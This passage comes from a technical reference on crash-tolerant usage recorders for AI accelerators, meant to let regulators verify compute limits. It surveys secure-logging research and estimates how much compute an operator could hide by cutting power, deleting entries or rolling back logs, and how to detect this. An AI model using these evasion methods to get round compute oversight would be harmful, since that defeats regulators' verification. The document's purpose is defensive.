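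### Keeping the energy store inside the tamper boundary

The processor designs assume that attackers can reach the external memory but not the inside of the chip. *SecPB* lists eavesdropping, altered data and replayed data as threats, but not disconnecting the battery. This omission is reasonable when the battery protects the owner's own data, but the operator of an AI chip may want the backup to fail. A capacitor on an accessible part of the circuit board is easy to remove or short-circuit.

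The energy-storage capacitor, the voltage detector and the wires connecting them should be inside the same tamper-resistant enclosure as the recorder. If the recorder relied on a warning signal from the server's power supply, the operator could block that signal without removing the capacitor.

The recorder should also test the capacitor, because capacitors age and an attacker might damage one without opening the enclosure. It can briefly draw a known amount of power and measure how far the voltage falls. With the 278-microfarad capacitor, drawing 50 milliwatts for one millisecond lowers the voltage from 3.3 volts by about 0.055 volts. If the capacitor had lost half its capacitance, the fall would be about 0.11 volts. The recorder could then prevent new work from starting until somebody replaced the capacitor.

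O'Gara and colleagues propose layers of batteries for equipment that needs continuous power. If someone removes a larger battery outside the enclosure, smaller ones inside trigger a response after a delay long enough for maintenance. A recorder that only has to finish one write can use a sealed capacitor instead, which avoids the problem of replacing batteries. The recorder would still need reservations and alternating slots in case the capacitor failed.

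## Logs that are shortened and then crashed

When a computer crashes, its last few log entries may never reach the disk. A verifier who rejected every incomplete log would penalize honest operators whose machines crashed, but excusing missing entries lets dishonest operators delete some. In *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, Blass and Noubir (2017) gave the name "crash attack" to removing log entries and then crashing the device so that the loss looks accidental.

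Blass and Noubir had in mind an intruder who breaks into someone else's computer and wants to hide the traces. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2017) note in *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* that such intruders mostly want to change the newest entries, which point to the break-in. An operator whose chips have just exceeded a limit would have a similar reason to delete the newest part of a usage record.

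### Why a new key for every entry is not enough

Many secure logs change their key after each entry. The device computes the next key from the current one,

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = F(*k*ᵢ),

and erases *k*ᵢ. The function F is easy to compute forwards but practically impossible to reverse. The tag on event *e*ᵢ is MAC(*k*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ), and the verifier, who knows the first key, can recompute all the others. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the current key, so they can't alter earlier entries without breaking their tags.

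The intruder can still delete entries 451 to 500, because the remaining 450 all pass their checks. The current key shows how many entries the device has made, so the verifier would notice the deletion if the device still held that key. The intruder therefore erases the key too, and then crashes the device.

A real crash can also erase the key. To update it, the device computes the new key, stores it and deletes the old one. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, point out that an operating system may swap the last two steps. If the device crashes after deleting the old key but before storing the new one, it has neither, so the verifier can receive a shortened log without a key after an accident as well as after an attack.

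### Crash integrity

Blass and Noubir turned this problem into a definition, called crash integrity, by describing a game. An attacker plays against a challenger, who runs the logging device:

1. The challenger sets up the device and gives the verifier a copy of its initial state, Σ₀.
2. The attacker chooses *n* events, and the challenger logs them.
3. The attacker takes over the device, reads its keys, changes whatever they like and crashes it. They also name the positions they have altered or deleted.
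4. The verifier examines the crashed state, Σ, by running Recover(Σ, Σ₀). The result is either ⊥, meaning that the log is untrustworthy, or a list of accepted entries.

The attacker wins if the verifier accepts an altered entry, or accepts a log that is missing a named entry when no accident could have caused the loss. A logging scheme has crash integrity if every attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of winning.

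To judge which losses an accident could explain, the verifier needs to estimate the cache size (*cs*), which is the largest number of events that a normal crash can destroy. If the log file ends at entry *n*′, the crash may have destroyed up to *cs* later events before they reached the file, damaged up to *cs* entries at the end of the file, or done some of each. The verifier can't tell which happened, so the "expendable set" contains all 2*cs* events from *n*′ − *cs* + 1 to *n*′ + *cs*.

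Suppose a recorder makes one entry a minute, *cs* = 64, and the file ends at entry 500. The expendable set then runs from entry 437 to entry 564. If the last 64 entries in the file are unreadable and the chip had made 64 more after them, the verifier has to excuse the loss of 128 minutes of records. A real crash would have destroyed at most 64 entries, but the verifier doesn't know how many the chip made after entry 500.

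This could hide far more compute than the unrecorded window. If a restart takes five minutes, an operator who ran the example chip for 128 minutes, ruined those 128 entries and then crashed the chip would hide 128 of every 133 minutes, or 96% of normal throughput. Cutting the power before each one-minute update would hide 17%.

A signed counter value from the chip would halve the allowance, because the verifier would know that the log should end at entry 564 and could excuse only the last 64 entries. A realistic value of *cs* would reduce it much further. Avizheh and colleagues set *cs* to about 15,000 for their desktop computer, which could receive about 500 events a second and might hold data in volatile memory for 30 seconds. At one entry a minute, the same 30 seconds cover at most one entry, so a value of 64 would be much too high. The designer of a usage record should derive *cs* from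 how long an entry stays volatile and how often the recorder makes one.

### Hiding which entries are new

Blass and Noubir also proposed a logging scheme, SLiC, that makes it hard for an intruder to find the newest entries. For each event, SLiC:

1. encrypts the event under the current key and adds a tag;
2. uses a secret seed to pick a pseudo-random position in the file;
3. moves the entry already at that position to the end of the file, and writes the new one in its place;
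4. advances the key and the seed, and erases the old ones.

In a file of 1,000 entries, SLiC might pick position 214, move the entry there to position 1,001, and write the new entry at position 214. The file starts with dummy entries, so even the first real entries can be hidden among them.

The verifier knows the original seed and can replay every choice of position. A real crash damages only the positions that the latest updates touched, but an intruder has to delete entries without knowing which positions those are. If the file has 10,000 positions and a crash could have damaged only 100 of them, an intruder who deletes ten at random has less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting only those 100.

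SLiC needs two disk writes per event instead of one. Anyone who wants to search the log must first decrypt it and put it back in order. The sorting also slows checking for long logs, although Blass and Noubir designed an optimised version that avoids this.

### An attacker who watches the log

SLiC assumes that the attacker sees the log only once, at the break-in. Avizheh and colleagues consider an "adaptive" attacker, who chooses the events and reads the log after each one. Such an attacker closely resembles an operator who decides what a chip computes and owns the disk that holds its log.

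The adaptive attacker copies SLiC's file after every event. To hide the latest events, they restore an earlier copy, erase the keys and crash the device. Every entry in the restored copy is genuine and was in its correct place when the copy was made, so the verifier accepts the copy. Avizheh and colleagues therefore add a third way for the attacker to win the game, by making the verifier accept a log that matches an earlier state.

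The argument applies to any scheme in which a crash may leave no trustworthy key. If a real crash can produce an old log with no key, the verifier has to accept that combination or reject honest operators. An attacker can produce exactly the same combination on purpose, so the verifier cannot tell the two cases apart by any calculation. Some state that shows how far the log had progressed must survive the crash, either on the device or elsewhere. A blockchain could hold it, but the device would have to contact the blockchain very often.

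### A second key that changes at random

Avizheh and colleagues instead keep two keys in a small protected memory, which the attacker can read only after taking over the device. One key changes with every entry, and the other changes at random, on average once every *m* entries.

At entry *i*, the device hashes the second key together with *i*. If the result falls below a threshold, which happens with probability 1/*m*, the device advances the second key and uses it to make the entry's tag. Otherwise it uses the first key. When the second key changes, the tag also covers that key's previous value, so that an attacker can't find out where the key last changed by testing its current value against recent entries.

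A crash can destroy a key only while the device is updating it. The second key rarely changes, so it nearly always survives an accident, and the verifier can treat its absence as a sign of tampering. The attacker must therefore leave the second key in place and hope that it fits the shortened log. Suppose they remove *cs* + *ℓ* entries, so that *ℓ* is the number beyond the normal allowance. Avizheh and colleagues bound their chance of success at

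(1 − 1/*m*)^*ℓ* × 1 / (⌊*cs*/*m*⌋ + 1).

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The first factor is the chance that the second key did not change during the *ℓ* entries that matter. The second factor comes from the number of keys the device might hold at the time of the attack. The proof treats these keys as equally likely.

A small *m* catches more attacks but makes an accidental crash more likely to destroy the second key. If α is the chance that a crash destroys a key due for an update, an accidental crash destroys both keys with probability α²/*m*. Avizheh and colleagues emphasise this false-alarm risk, but their checking procedure rejects a log if the second key alone is missing, which has probability α/*m*. The table uses *cs* = 64 and an assumed α of 10%.

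| Average entries between changes, *m* | Attack succeeds, 16 extra entries | Attack succeeds, 64 extra entries | Honest crashes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06% | under 0.0001% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 64 | 39% | 18% | 0.2% |

The attacker's chances may be higher than this. An attacker who waits until every pending entry has reached the disk can be sure the device holds the latest second key, which seems to remove the formula's second factor. With *m* = 16 and 16 extra entries, the chance of success would then be 36% instead of 7%.

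Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slow keys that change at different rates, since an accident is unlikely to destroy all of them. They also analyse a version in which the second key changes exactly once in every *m* entries, where *m* is smaller than *cs*. The attacker's chance is then (*m* − *ℓ*)/(*m* + *cs*), which falls to almost zero once *ℓ* reaches *m*.

The experiments used *m* = 2¹⁴, or 16,384, roughly equal to the estimated *cs*. At that setting, an attacker would have an 18% chance of successfully removing 16,384 entries beyond the allowance, so the scheme reliably catches only very long deletions. The gaps between key changes averaged close to 16,384 entries, as intended, but the longest was about 80,000.

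They also measured how long each method took to log 2²⁰ events, slightly more than a million, of 160 characters each:

| Method | Desktop PC | Raspberry Pi 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 s | 19 s |
| Two keys | 40 s | 324 s |
| SLiC | 96 s | 789 s |

So SLiC was about 47 times slower than plain logging on the desktop, whereas Blass and Noubir had reported that it was 20 times slower on a laptop. Avizheh and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from differences in hardware or in the function that generates the keys. The slowdown hardly matters for a usage record, because even on the Raspberry Pi SLiC took less than a millisecond per event. Checking the two-key log took 37 seconds on the desktop and about five minutes on the Pi.

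### Recovering lost entries

If the verifier can recover the missing entries, nobody has to decide why they disappeared. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) describes a method that spreads each entry over several cells of a table. The device encrypts the entry and combines it with the contents of about five pseudo-randomly chosen cells, using the same bit-flipping operation (⊕) as encrypted memory.

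If a cell holds *x* ⊕ *y* and the verifier knows *x*, they can calculate *y*. Each cell gives one equation that links several entries. The verifier knows which entries went into which cells, and the table has more cells than entries, so the equations remain solvable when some cells are missing. If each entry goes into five cells, the table takes only 12% more space than the entries need, and the verifier can recover up to √*n* lost entries out of *n*. Five years of one-minute entries is about 2.6 million entries, so the verifier could recover about 1,600, or 27 hours of records.

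The extra space is proportionally larger for short entries. Blass and Noubir patented a version, *Secure and encrypted logging systems and methods with data recovery* (2021), in which each cell also has room for four security values. With 128-bit values, a 48-byte usage entry would need a 112-byte cell, making the table about 2.6 times as large as the plain entries. Two ordinary copies on separate drives would take up slightly less space and would survive the loss of a whole drive.

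Coding also can't undo a rollback, because an older copy of the table never contained the later entries. Coding mainly helps honest operators whose disks lose data. There seems to be little newer research directly on the crash attack, although REBOUND (2025) also protects an audit log across crashes.

### What an operator can do without the keys

All these schemes are designed for an attacker who eventually gets the keys. Van der Veeken (2018) assumes the same in *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*, a thesis about devices left unattended in hostile territory, where an enemy can open them. The thesis proposes shielding the last log entry to limit crash attacks. The keys of an uncompromised on-chip recorder stay secret, so an operator who controls only the power and the external storage has fewer options than an attacker who has the keys.

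| Attack | Intruder who gets the keys | Operator without the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Add false entries | Possible after the break-in | Not possible |
| Erase the keys and blame a crash | Possible | Not possible if the keys survive power cuts |
| Delete entries or restore an old log | Possible | Possible, but a monotonic counter reveals it |
| Cut the power before the chip records its work | Possible | Possible, and leaves no missing entry |

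The impossibility argument no longer applies if the recorder's protected state always survives a power cut, because the verifier can then refuse any log that arrives without that state. Alternating memory slots therefore matter for detecting attacks as well as avoiding data loss. If a torn write could erase the state, the operator would again have an innocent explanation for its absence.

SLiC adds little protection against such an operator, who can watch each entry arrive and keep copies of the whole file. Its two-key scheme is also unnecessary where the chip has a counter, since a counter gives the exact number of entries and the second key gives only an estimate. The scheme might help if the durable memory allows very few changes. With 2,000 one-way bits and one-minute entries for five years, the recorder could advance its second key about once every 1,315 entries, or 22 hours. An operator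 who couldn't see the changes to memory could delete the last hour of records unnoticed 96% of the time, but the last week only about once in 2,000 attempts.

Even with a counter, the operator can delete entries without crashing the chip and blame the disk for the loss. The recorder can limit the damage by putting its running total of operations in every entry. If entry 436 gives a total of 1.000 × 10²⁰ and entry 565 gives 1.077 × 10²⁰, the verifier knows that the chip performed about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations in between, even if all 128 entries between them are missing. The verifier can then accept the operator's explanation and still count those operations. The deletion would still hide when the chip did the work and for which customer, which matters if the rule concerns daily limits or particular users.

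Neither running totals nor any of these logging schemes help with work that the chip never recorded.

### Protecting entries sooner

An audit system can also shorten how long a new entry is vulnerable. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) describes a system that sends a computer's log entries to a separate storage device that the computer can't alter. Earlier systems often collected entries for seconds before protecting them, but an attacker may need only a few hundred milliseconds to tamper with waiting entries. Those systems batched entries because small messages are slow to send. On one connection that Ahmad and colleagues tested, sending data in one-megabyte batches was 78 times faster than in 512-byte pieces.

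HardLog stores all waiting entries before it allows a critical event, such as starting a program or changing permissions. It stores entries for other events within 15 milliseconds. The system slowed a range of ordinary programs by 6.3% on average. Because the attacker can't reach the entries themselves, HardLog also avoids the false alarms that other systems raise when an ordinary crash wipes integrity data from memory.

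In 15 milliseconds, the example chip performs 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, 1/4,000 of what it performs in a minute. If each restart takes five minutes, an operator who cut the power before every update could hide only 0.005% of the chip's normal throughput. But a chip that was always busy would need about 10.5 billion durable writes over five years. If each memory location lasts for 100,000 writes, these would have to be spread across more than 100,000 locations.

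Ahmad and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. Their prototype connects to the computer by USB, and an operator could unplug it. For an AI chip, the storage device and its backup power would have to be inside the tamper-resistant enclosure.

HardLog's treatment of critical events is easier to apply to AI chips. A recorder that uses reservations already works this way, with the start of each reservation as the critical event.

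## Restarting after an unclean shutdown

When power returns after an unclean shutdown, the recorder can rely only on its durable memory. It has to work out where the record ends, how much compute to count for the interrupted work, and whether the chip may run again. The procedure below assumes a recorder that reserves work in advance, keeps its latest entries on the chip in alternating slots, and copies each entry to a log on the operator's disk.

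### A restart procedure

The recorder can recognise an unclean shutdown by keeping a durable "open" mark that only an orderly shutdown clears. TPMs have a similar mark. The TPM code in Android writes the shutdown type to durable memory when the TPM shuts down in an orderly way, and other parts of the code check for a value meaning that it did not.

The simplest place to store the mark is in the entries. A reservation entry marks the record as open, and at an orderly shutdown the recorder writes a closing entry that gives the exact amount of work done and marks the record as closed. The mark and the total change in the same write, so a power cut can't leave one updated without the other.

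At each start, the recorder keeps the accelerator disabled while it carries out these steps:

1. It reads the latest entry on the chip to see whether the record is open.
2. It writes a fresh copy of that entry, in case a torn write left it barely readable.
3. It finds the last valid entry in the log on the disk and compares its number with the chip's counter, which in this design is the number of the latest entry on the chip. If the disk lacks entries that the chip still holds, the recorder writes them again.
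4. It settles the interrupted reservation by treating all of it as used.
5. It writes a gap entry, first on the chip and then to the disk.
6. It reserves the next portion of work and enables the accelerator.

After an orderly shutdown, the recorder needs only steps 1, 3 and 6.

Suppose entry 500 reserves 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, a minute of work for the example chip, and brings the total to 3 × 10¹⁹. The power fails 20 seconds later. At the next start, the recorder writes gap entry 501, which contains the restart number (say, 12), the same total of 3 × 10¹⁹, and the maximum possible overcount of 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The true overcount is 4 × 10¹⁶, but the recorder can't determine that. If a recorder saves its count after the work instead, its gap entry has to include how much work may be missing from the total, and the verifier has to add that amount.

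The gap entry can't show how long the power was off unless the recorder has a clock that kept running. If the verifier needs to know, the chip could request a signed message containing the current time before it resumes work.

### If the power fails again during the restart

| When the power fails | Latest entry on the chip | What the next start does |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 4 | Reservation 500 | Begins the procedure again |
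| Step 5, before the gap entry is durable | Reservation 500 | Writes the same gap entry 501 |
| Step 5, before the gap entry reaches the disk | Gap entry 501 | Copies it to the disk and adds no other |
| Step 6, before the new reservation is durable | Gap entry 501 | Makes reservation 502 |
| After step 6 | Reservation 502 | Writes gap entry 503 for that reservation |

The recorder can repeat the procedure any number of times without changing the result, a property called idempotence. This holds because the chip can't work before step 6 and the recorder derives the gap entry only from what is already in durable memory.

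Small design mistakes would break this property. If the recorder counted a new reservation at every restart attempt, five failed restarts with 26-minute reservations would add 130 minutes of work the chip never did. If it cleared the open mark before the gap entry was durable, a power cut between the two writes would leave a record that looked properly closed. An operator who could reliably cut power at that moment could hide every crash.

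The restart number must also come from earlier entries. If it rose at every power-on, repeated attempts would produce different versions of entry 501. The drawback is that failed restarts leave no trace. A verifier who wants to detect them needs a separate count of power-ons, and updating that count would wear the memory a little at each start.

Repeated attempts can also make a device reuse a counter value in encryption, as can happen with encrypted memory after a crash. Chiavassa, Gandino and colleagues therefore chose random numbers over a counter in *Secure Intermittent Computing with ARM TrustZone on the Cortex-M*, which describes a system that encrypts a small device's saved state. A recorder that encrypts its gap entries would face the same risk if the entries contained anything that varied between attempts, such as a temperature reading.

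### Safety and liveness

Repeating the procedure doesn't help if the disk has lost entries that the chip no longer holds, or if none of the slots on the chip are readable. The designer then has to choose between safety, meaning that the recorder never resumes from a wrong state, and liveness, meaning that it can always resume eventually. An innocent fault can permanently disable a chip that favors safety, but a chip that favors liveness accepts whatever state it finds, so an operator can damage the record on purpose and continue from a lower total.

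Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020) chose safety in *Trust Management as a Service*. Their system, PALÆMON, stores keys and file hashes for other programs and releases them only to approved software. One early user sold machine-learning software and wanted to limit how many models a customer could produce with it. The customer might try to evade the limit by restoring an older state.

PALÆMON compares a version number in its database with a hardware counter. Suppose both are 7. At start-up, PALÆMON raises the counter to 8 before it accepts any request, and it raises the version number to 8 only at the end of an orderly shutdown. After a crash, the counter is 8 but the version number is still 7, so PALÆMON exits whenever somebody tries to start it. This happens even if the crash comes immediately after start-up, when no data can have changed.

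The method needs one counter increment per session, however many updates the session contains. This is a considerable advantage on Intel's platform, where the counters accept at most 20 increments a second and wear out. Gregor and colleagues treat a crash as an attack. They expect PALÆMON to run on well-maintained servers with backup power, and another copy of the service to take over after an unplanned outage.

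An AI chip has no equivalent of this takeover. A spare accelerator can continue the job, but the disabled one stays unusable. PALÆMON's optional "strict mode" for the programs it serves is closer to what a regulator might want. If a program stops without reporting the final state of its files, it can restart only after a board of stakeholders approves. If each of 10,000 chips had one unclean shutdown a year, such a board would receive about 27 requests a day, and a single power failure at the site could produce 10,000 at once.

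Strict rules can also lead to false accusations. If a crash happens after the counter is raised but before the matching state is saved, a protected program "might falsely accuse the correct server" of a rollback (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017, *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*). Keeping the latest entry on the chip prevents this after ordinary crashes, but not when a disk or memory has failed.

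Brandenburger and colleagues rely on a server's clients instead of hardware counters. Each client records how far the server's history had progressed when it last used the server, so it can detect a return to an earlier state. Each reply from the server also indicates which of the client's past operations other clients have since seen.

A verifier can provide the same kind of memory for an AI chip by keeping its last signed reading. This also makes a safe recovery possible when the chip's own record is beyond repair. If the last reading gave a total of *C* at time *t*₀, the regulator could sign a recovery entry at time *t*₁ that sets the total to

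*C* + *r*(*t*₁ − *t*₀),

where *r* is the chip's top speed. This charges the operator as if the chip had worked flat out since the last reading, so destroying the record can't lower the total. With daily readings, one recovery adds at most 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations for the example chip. If 10,000 chips needed it at once, the overcharge could reach 8.6% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, compared with 0.36% if readings were hourly. The recovery doesn't show when the chip worked or for which customer, and the regulator might still want to inspect the chip.

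### Devices that lose power all the time

Small sensors that run on solar power or vibration may lose power many times a day, so they can't treat a power cut as an attack. They save checkpoints and continue from the latest one when they have enough energy. *Secure and Stateful Power Transitions in Embedded Systems*, by Krishnan, Suslowicz and Schaumont, describes a protocol for such devices that is also designed for cases where an attacker controls the power supply and can alter most of the memory while the device is off.

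The device keeps two encrypted checkpoints in alternating slots and chains their authentication tags by computing each tag partly from the previous one. At every start, it finds the checkpoint whose tag fits the chain, restores it, and writes a new checkpoint to the other slot. Every completed restart therefore adds a tag to the chain, much as a gap entry would. If neither checkpoint's tag fits, the device must at least halt, or clear its memory and restart.

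The protocol relies on a small reserve of energy to finish writing the tag. Krishnan and colleagues found that the ordinary capacitors on their test board, about 10 microfarads in total, could power the device long enough to overwrite 16 kilobytes after a power failure. The board used ferroelectric memory, which needs much less energy to write than flash. In *Secure Application Continuity in Intermittent Systems*, Suslowicz, Krishnan and colleagues measured an earlier version without encryption. Checking the tags raised the energy needed to restore a checkpoint from 3.79 to 42.96 microjoules with a hardware encryption unit, and to 57.02 microjoules in software. The extra energy is trivial for an AI accelerator, though it is a heavy burden for a solar-powered sensor.

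Chiavassa and colleagues adapted the protocol to a commercial microcontroller, where saving or restoring a checkpoint took 20 to 40 milliseconds. The device stores the random number for its latest checkpoint in internal flash and accepts only the checkpoint that matches it. If a power cut corrupts this number, every checkpoint becomes invalid, which is safe but can stop the device from making progress. Alternating slots would reduce this risk. The flash should last about 52 years at one checkpoint a second, because the device spreads the numbers over 256 kilobytes. This suggests wear needn't rule out one-second reservations on an AI chip.

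These protocols make sure that a program continues from the right place, but they don't count all the work it has done. If a device loses power halfway between checkpoints, it repeats the work done since the last one, and its restored state has no record of the first attempt. A usage record has to count both attempts, so it still needs reservations.

### How TPMs respond to a missing shutdown

TPMs keep working after an unclean shutdown, but repeated ones can lock the user out. To prevent password guessing, a TPM counts failed attempts and locks the user out when the count gets too high. According to the notes on a change to the Linux kernel's *tpm* driver, a TPM that loses power without receiving a shutdown command also adds one to this count. This is presumably because the power cut may have erased the record of a failed guess from volatile memory, as in the iPhone attack.

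The same rule can harm honest users. An earlier change to the Linux kernel fixed drivers that didn't send the shutdown command, an omission that some TPMs treated as an attack. Both notes predate the current TPM specification, which the Trusted Computing Group published in March 2026, so newer TPMs may behave differently.

An AI chip's recorder should therefore close the record with its own voltage detector and capacitor, and not depend on the host's driver.

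After an unclean shutdown, the TPM marks clock readings that may be repeats with a yes-or-no value, which wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a reference page for programmers, lists as "safe". The clock falls back by at most 70 minutes, so after about that much running time it has passed every earlier reading and no longer needs the flag. A usage record needs a permanent gap entry because more running time doesn't restore the missing work.

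### Accounting for money lost in transit

Mondex, an electronic payment system developed at the British bank NatWest, stored money on smartcards. A smartcard loses power as soon as somebody pulls it out of the reader, so the system had to handle power cuts in the middle of a payment. *An Electronic Purse* (Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock, 2000) contains a simplified specification of the system, with proofs. In a payment, the receiving card requests an amount, the paying card deducts and sends it, and the receiving card acknowledges it.

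The specification requires that the sum of all balances never increases, and that the balances plus any lost money always add up to the same amount. Suppose one card holds £10, another holds £5, and the first pays the second £3. If the receiving card loses power after the paying card has deducted the money, the balances are £7 and £5. The missing £3 must be counted as lost, so the total is still £15.

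A card logs any abandoned payment that may have lost money. The receiving card does this if it has requested the money but not received it, and the paying card if it has sent the money but received no acknowledgement. Once both cards have logged any abandoned payment, a comparison of their logs shows what happened:

| Receiving card's log | Paying card's log | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the payment | Lists the payment | The money disappeared in transit |
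| Lists the payment | Does not list it | The paying card never sent the money |
| Does not list it | Lists the payment | The money arrived, but the acknowledgement did not |

A usage record can follow a similar rule, with every reserved operation ending up either as measured work or in a gap entry. Let *M* be all the work in completed reservations and closing entries, and *G* the sum of the limits in the gap entries. After an orderly shutdown, the work actually done, *A*, satisfies

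*M* ≤ *A* ≤ *M* + *G*.

If the example chip has 40 unclean shutdowns in a year with 60-second reservations, *G* is 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 0.008% of a full year's work. The verifier can use the upper limit to enforce a rule and still see how much of the total is uncertain. In Mondex, the other card's log can resolve this kind of uncertainty, but an interrupted computation usually has no second record that the verifier can trust.

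### Resets, driver reloads and firmware updates

Some resets restart the chip's logic without cutting its power. If the model's weights stay in the accelerator's memory, the operator doesn't have to save and reload a checkpoint, and the restart may take seconds instead of minutes. Such fast restarts would seriously weaken a recorder that saves its count after the work. If the recorder saved every 60 seconds and the operator reset the chip just before each save, five-second restarts would let the operator hide work equal to 92% of the chip's normal throughput, compared with 17% for five-minute restarts. Saving every second would still let an operator with five-second restarts hide 17%.

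The designer can prevent this by routing every reset signal through the recorder. Because the power is still on, the recorder can stop the accelerator and save the exact count before allowing the reset. If the recorder itself resets unexpectedly, it should follow the full restart procedure, because the count left in its working memory may be incomplete.

A driver reload should have no effect on the record at all, unlike Nvidia's energy total, which starts again each time.

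Firmware updates are harder because they change the program that keeps the record. Protected programs often encrypt their saved state with a key tied to one exact version of the software, so a new version couldn't read the old total. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Keyfort, a toolkit for cars and small connected devices that ties each monotonic counter to an identifier shared by all versions of a program.

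During an update, Keyfort loads the new version of the program but doesn't run it yet. The old version encrypts its state with a fresh key and stops, and Keyfort switches to the new one. Keyfort deletes its notes on the update only after destroying the old version. If the update takes too long, the old version resumes. The two versions can therefore never run at the same time and produce conflicting records. The interruption lasts about 10 milliseconds for a program with up to 16 kilobytes of state.

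A recorder could use the same order, writing a closing entry before the update and recording the new version number in the next entry. But Keyfort treats any difference between the counter and the saved state as an attempted rollback, so it appears to have the false-accusation problem that Brandenburger and colleagues describe. A recorder would do better to use its own restart procedure after a failed update.

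### Chips that never restart

A chip that breaks for good never writes a gap entry. Its log may survive on the operator's disk, but the operator could have removed the newest entries, and the chip can no longer provide a counter value to check the log against. The log therefore proves only that the chip did at least the work it lists.

To set an upper limit on unrecorded operations, the verifier has to use the time since the last signed reading. An example chip that fails just before a monthly reading may have done up to 2.6 × 10²¹ operations since the previous one. About 3,900 such chips could together have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. With daily readings, more than 115,000 chips would be needed. If the chips run under licences, the unused allowance at the last reading gives another upper limit, which may be lower.

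## Telling deliberate crashes from ordinary failures

A gap entry records that a chip stopped uncleanly and how much work is in doubt, but not why it stopped. The reason hardly matters if the recorder reserves work in advance, but if it saves its count after the work, each power cut can hide up to one recording interval of work. The verifier then has to judge whether the chip crashes more often, or at more convenient times, than ordinary failures would explain.

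### How often accelerators fail

Several large operators have published how often failures interrupt their training jobs. An early example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that Meta had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two of Meta's research clusters. The table converts these and later figures to a common unit, assuming eight GPUs per server.

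| Fleet | Period | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Failures per server a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 54 days | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Meta research, 16,000 GPUs (Kokolis and colleagues) | 11 months | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Meta research, 8,000 GPUs (Kokolis and colleagues) | 11 months | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 504 B200 GPUs (Lablup) | 55 days in 2025 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 74 days, inferred from the counts | 2.3 | 0.84 |

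The failure rate can vary more within one fleet than between fleets. On the larger research cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. Some of the increases came from new health checks, which detected failures that nobody had been counting.

### Which failures interrupt a recorder

These figures count interrupted jobs, and many interrupted jobs would not affect a usage record:

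- In a job failure, the program stops but the chip keeps its power, so the recorder carries on.
- A device reset keeps the power on, and leaves a gap only if the designer hasn't routed resets through the recorder.
- A power loss always interrupts the recorder, though a capacitor may give it time to close the record.

A server reboot may be either a reset or a power loss, depending on whether the accelerators lose power.

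Software causes most interruptions in some fleets. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. Errors in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, made up 36.1% of them, and engineers' restarts to change code or data made up 17.3%. Operating-system crashes accounted for 0.4% and unavailable GPUs for 0.1%. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting the program on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in one set of large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

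Hardware faults more often need a reset. Of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded, six had error codes that call for a GPU reset, two had codes that call for a server reboot, and two had codes that call for only a program restart. The other seven had no such code. Staff may also reset more chips than the fault requires. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, they reset the whole server even when only one GPU had failed (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*). A single fault could therefore leave gap entries on several chips.

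Power losses are the hardest to count. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, and only one, during a tornado, came from a power fluctuation. The others came from file systems, networks and maintenance. In Meta's newest figures, system reboots make up 5.6% of interruptions. A chip would have about 0.05 unclean shutdowns a year if only those reboots cut the power, and 0.84 if every interruption did. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, or about 0.24 to 0.6 a year. A rate of 0.2 accidental unclean shutdowns a year is a plausible assumption, but nobody appears to have measured it.

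### Counting crashes

The calculations from here on are this reference's own unless they name a source. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of exactly *k* crashes in *t* years follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = *e*^(−λ*t*) (λ*t*)^*k* / *k*!

The table applies this to one year at λ = 0.2.

| Crashes in a year | Chance for one honest chip | Honest chips expected in a fleet of 100,000 |
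|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1.8% | 1,752 |
| 3 or more | 0.11% | 115 |
| 4 or more | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 |
| 5 or more | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 |
| 6 or more | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.007 |

An honest chip has only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of crashing four or more times in a year, but in a fleet of 100,000 honest chips, about six will do so by chance. To keep the chance of flagging any honest chip in the fleet below 1%, the verifier would have to wait until a chip had crashed six times in a year.

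The result also depends heavily on λ, the honest crash rate. If λ were 0.84 a year instead of 0.2, about 1,070 honest chips in the fleet would have four or more crashes.

Extensive evasion on a single chip can be detected without statistics. With one-minute updates and five-minute restarts, an operator would have to cut the power 240 times a day to run the example chip unrecorded. A broken chip might crash as often, but its owner would soon take it out of service. The crash count is more useful against an operator who makes a few cuts per chip across a large fleet, though this is also where the simple test works least well.

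### Faulty machines

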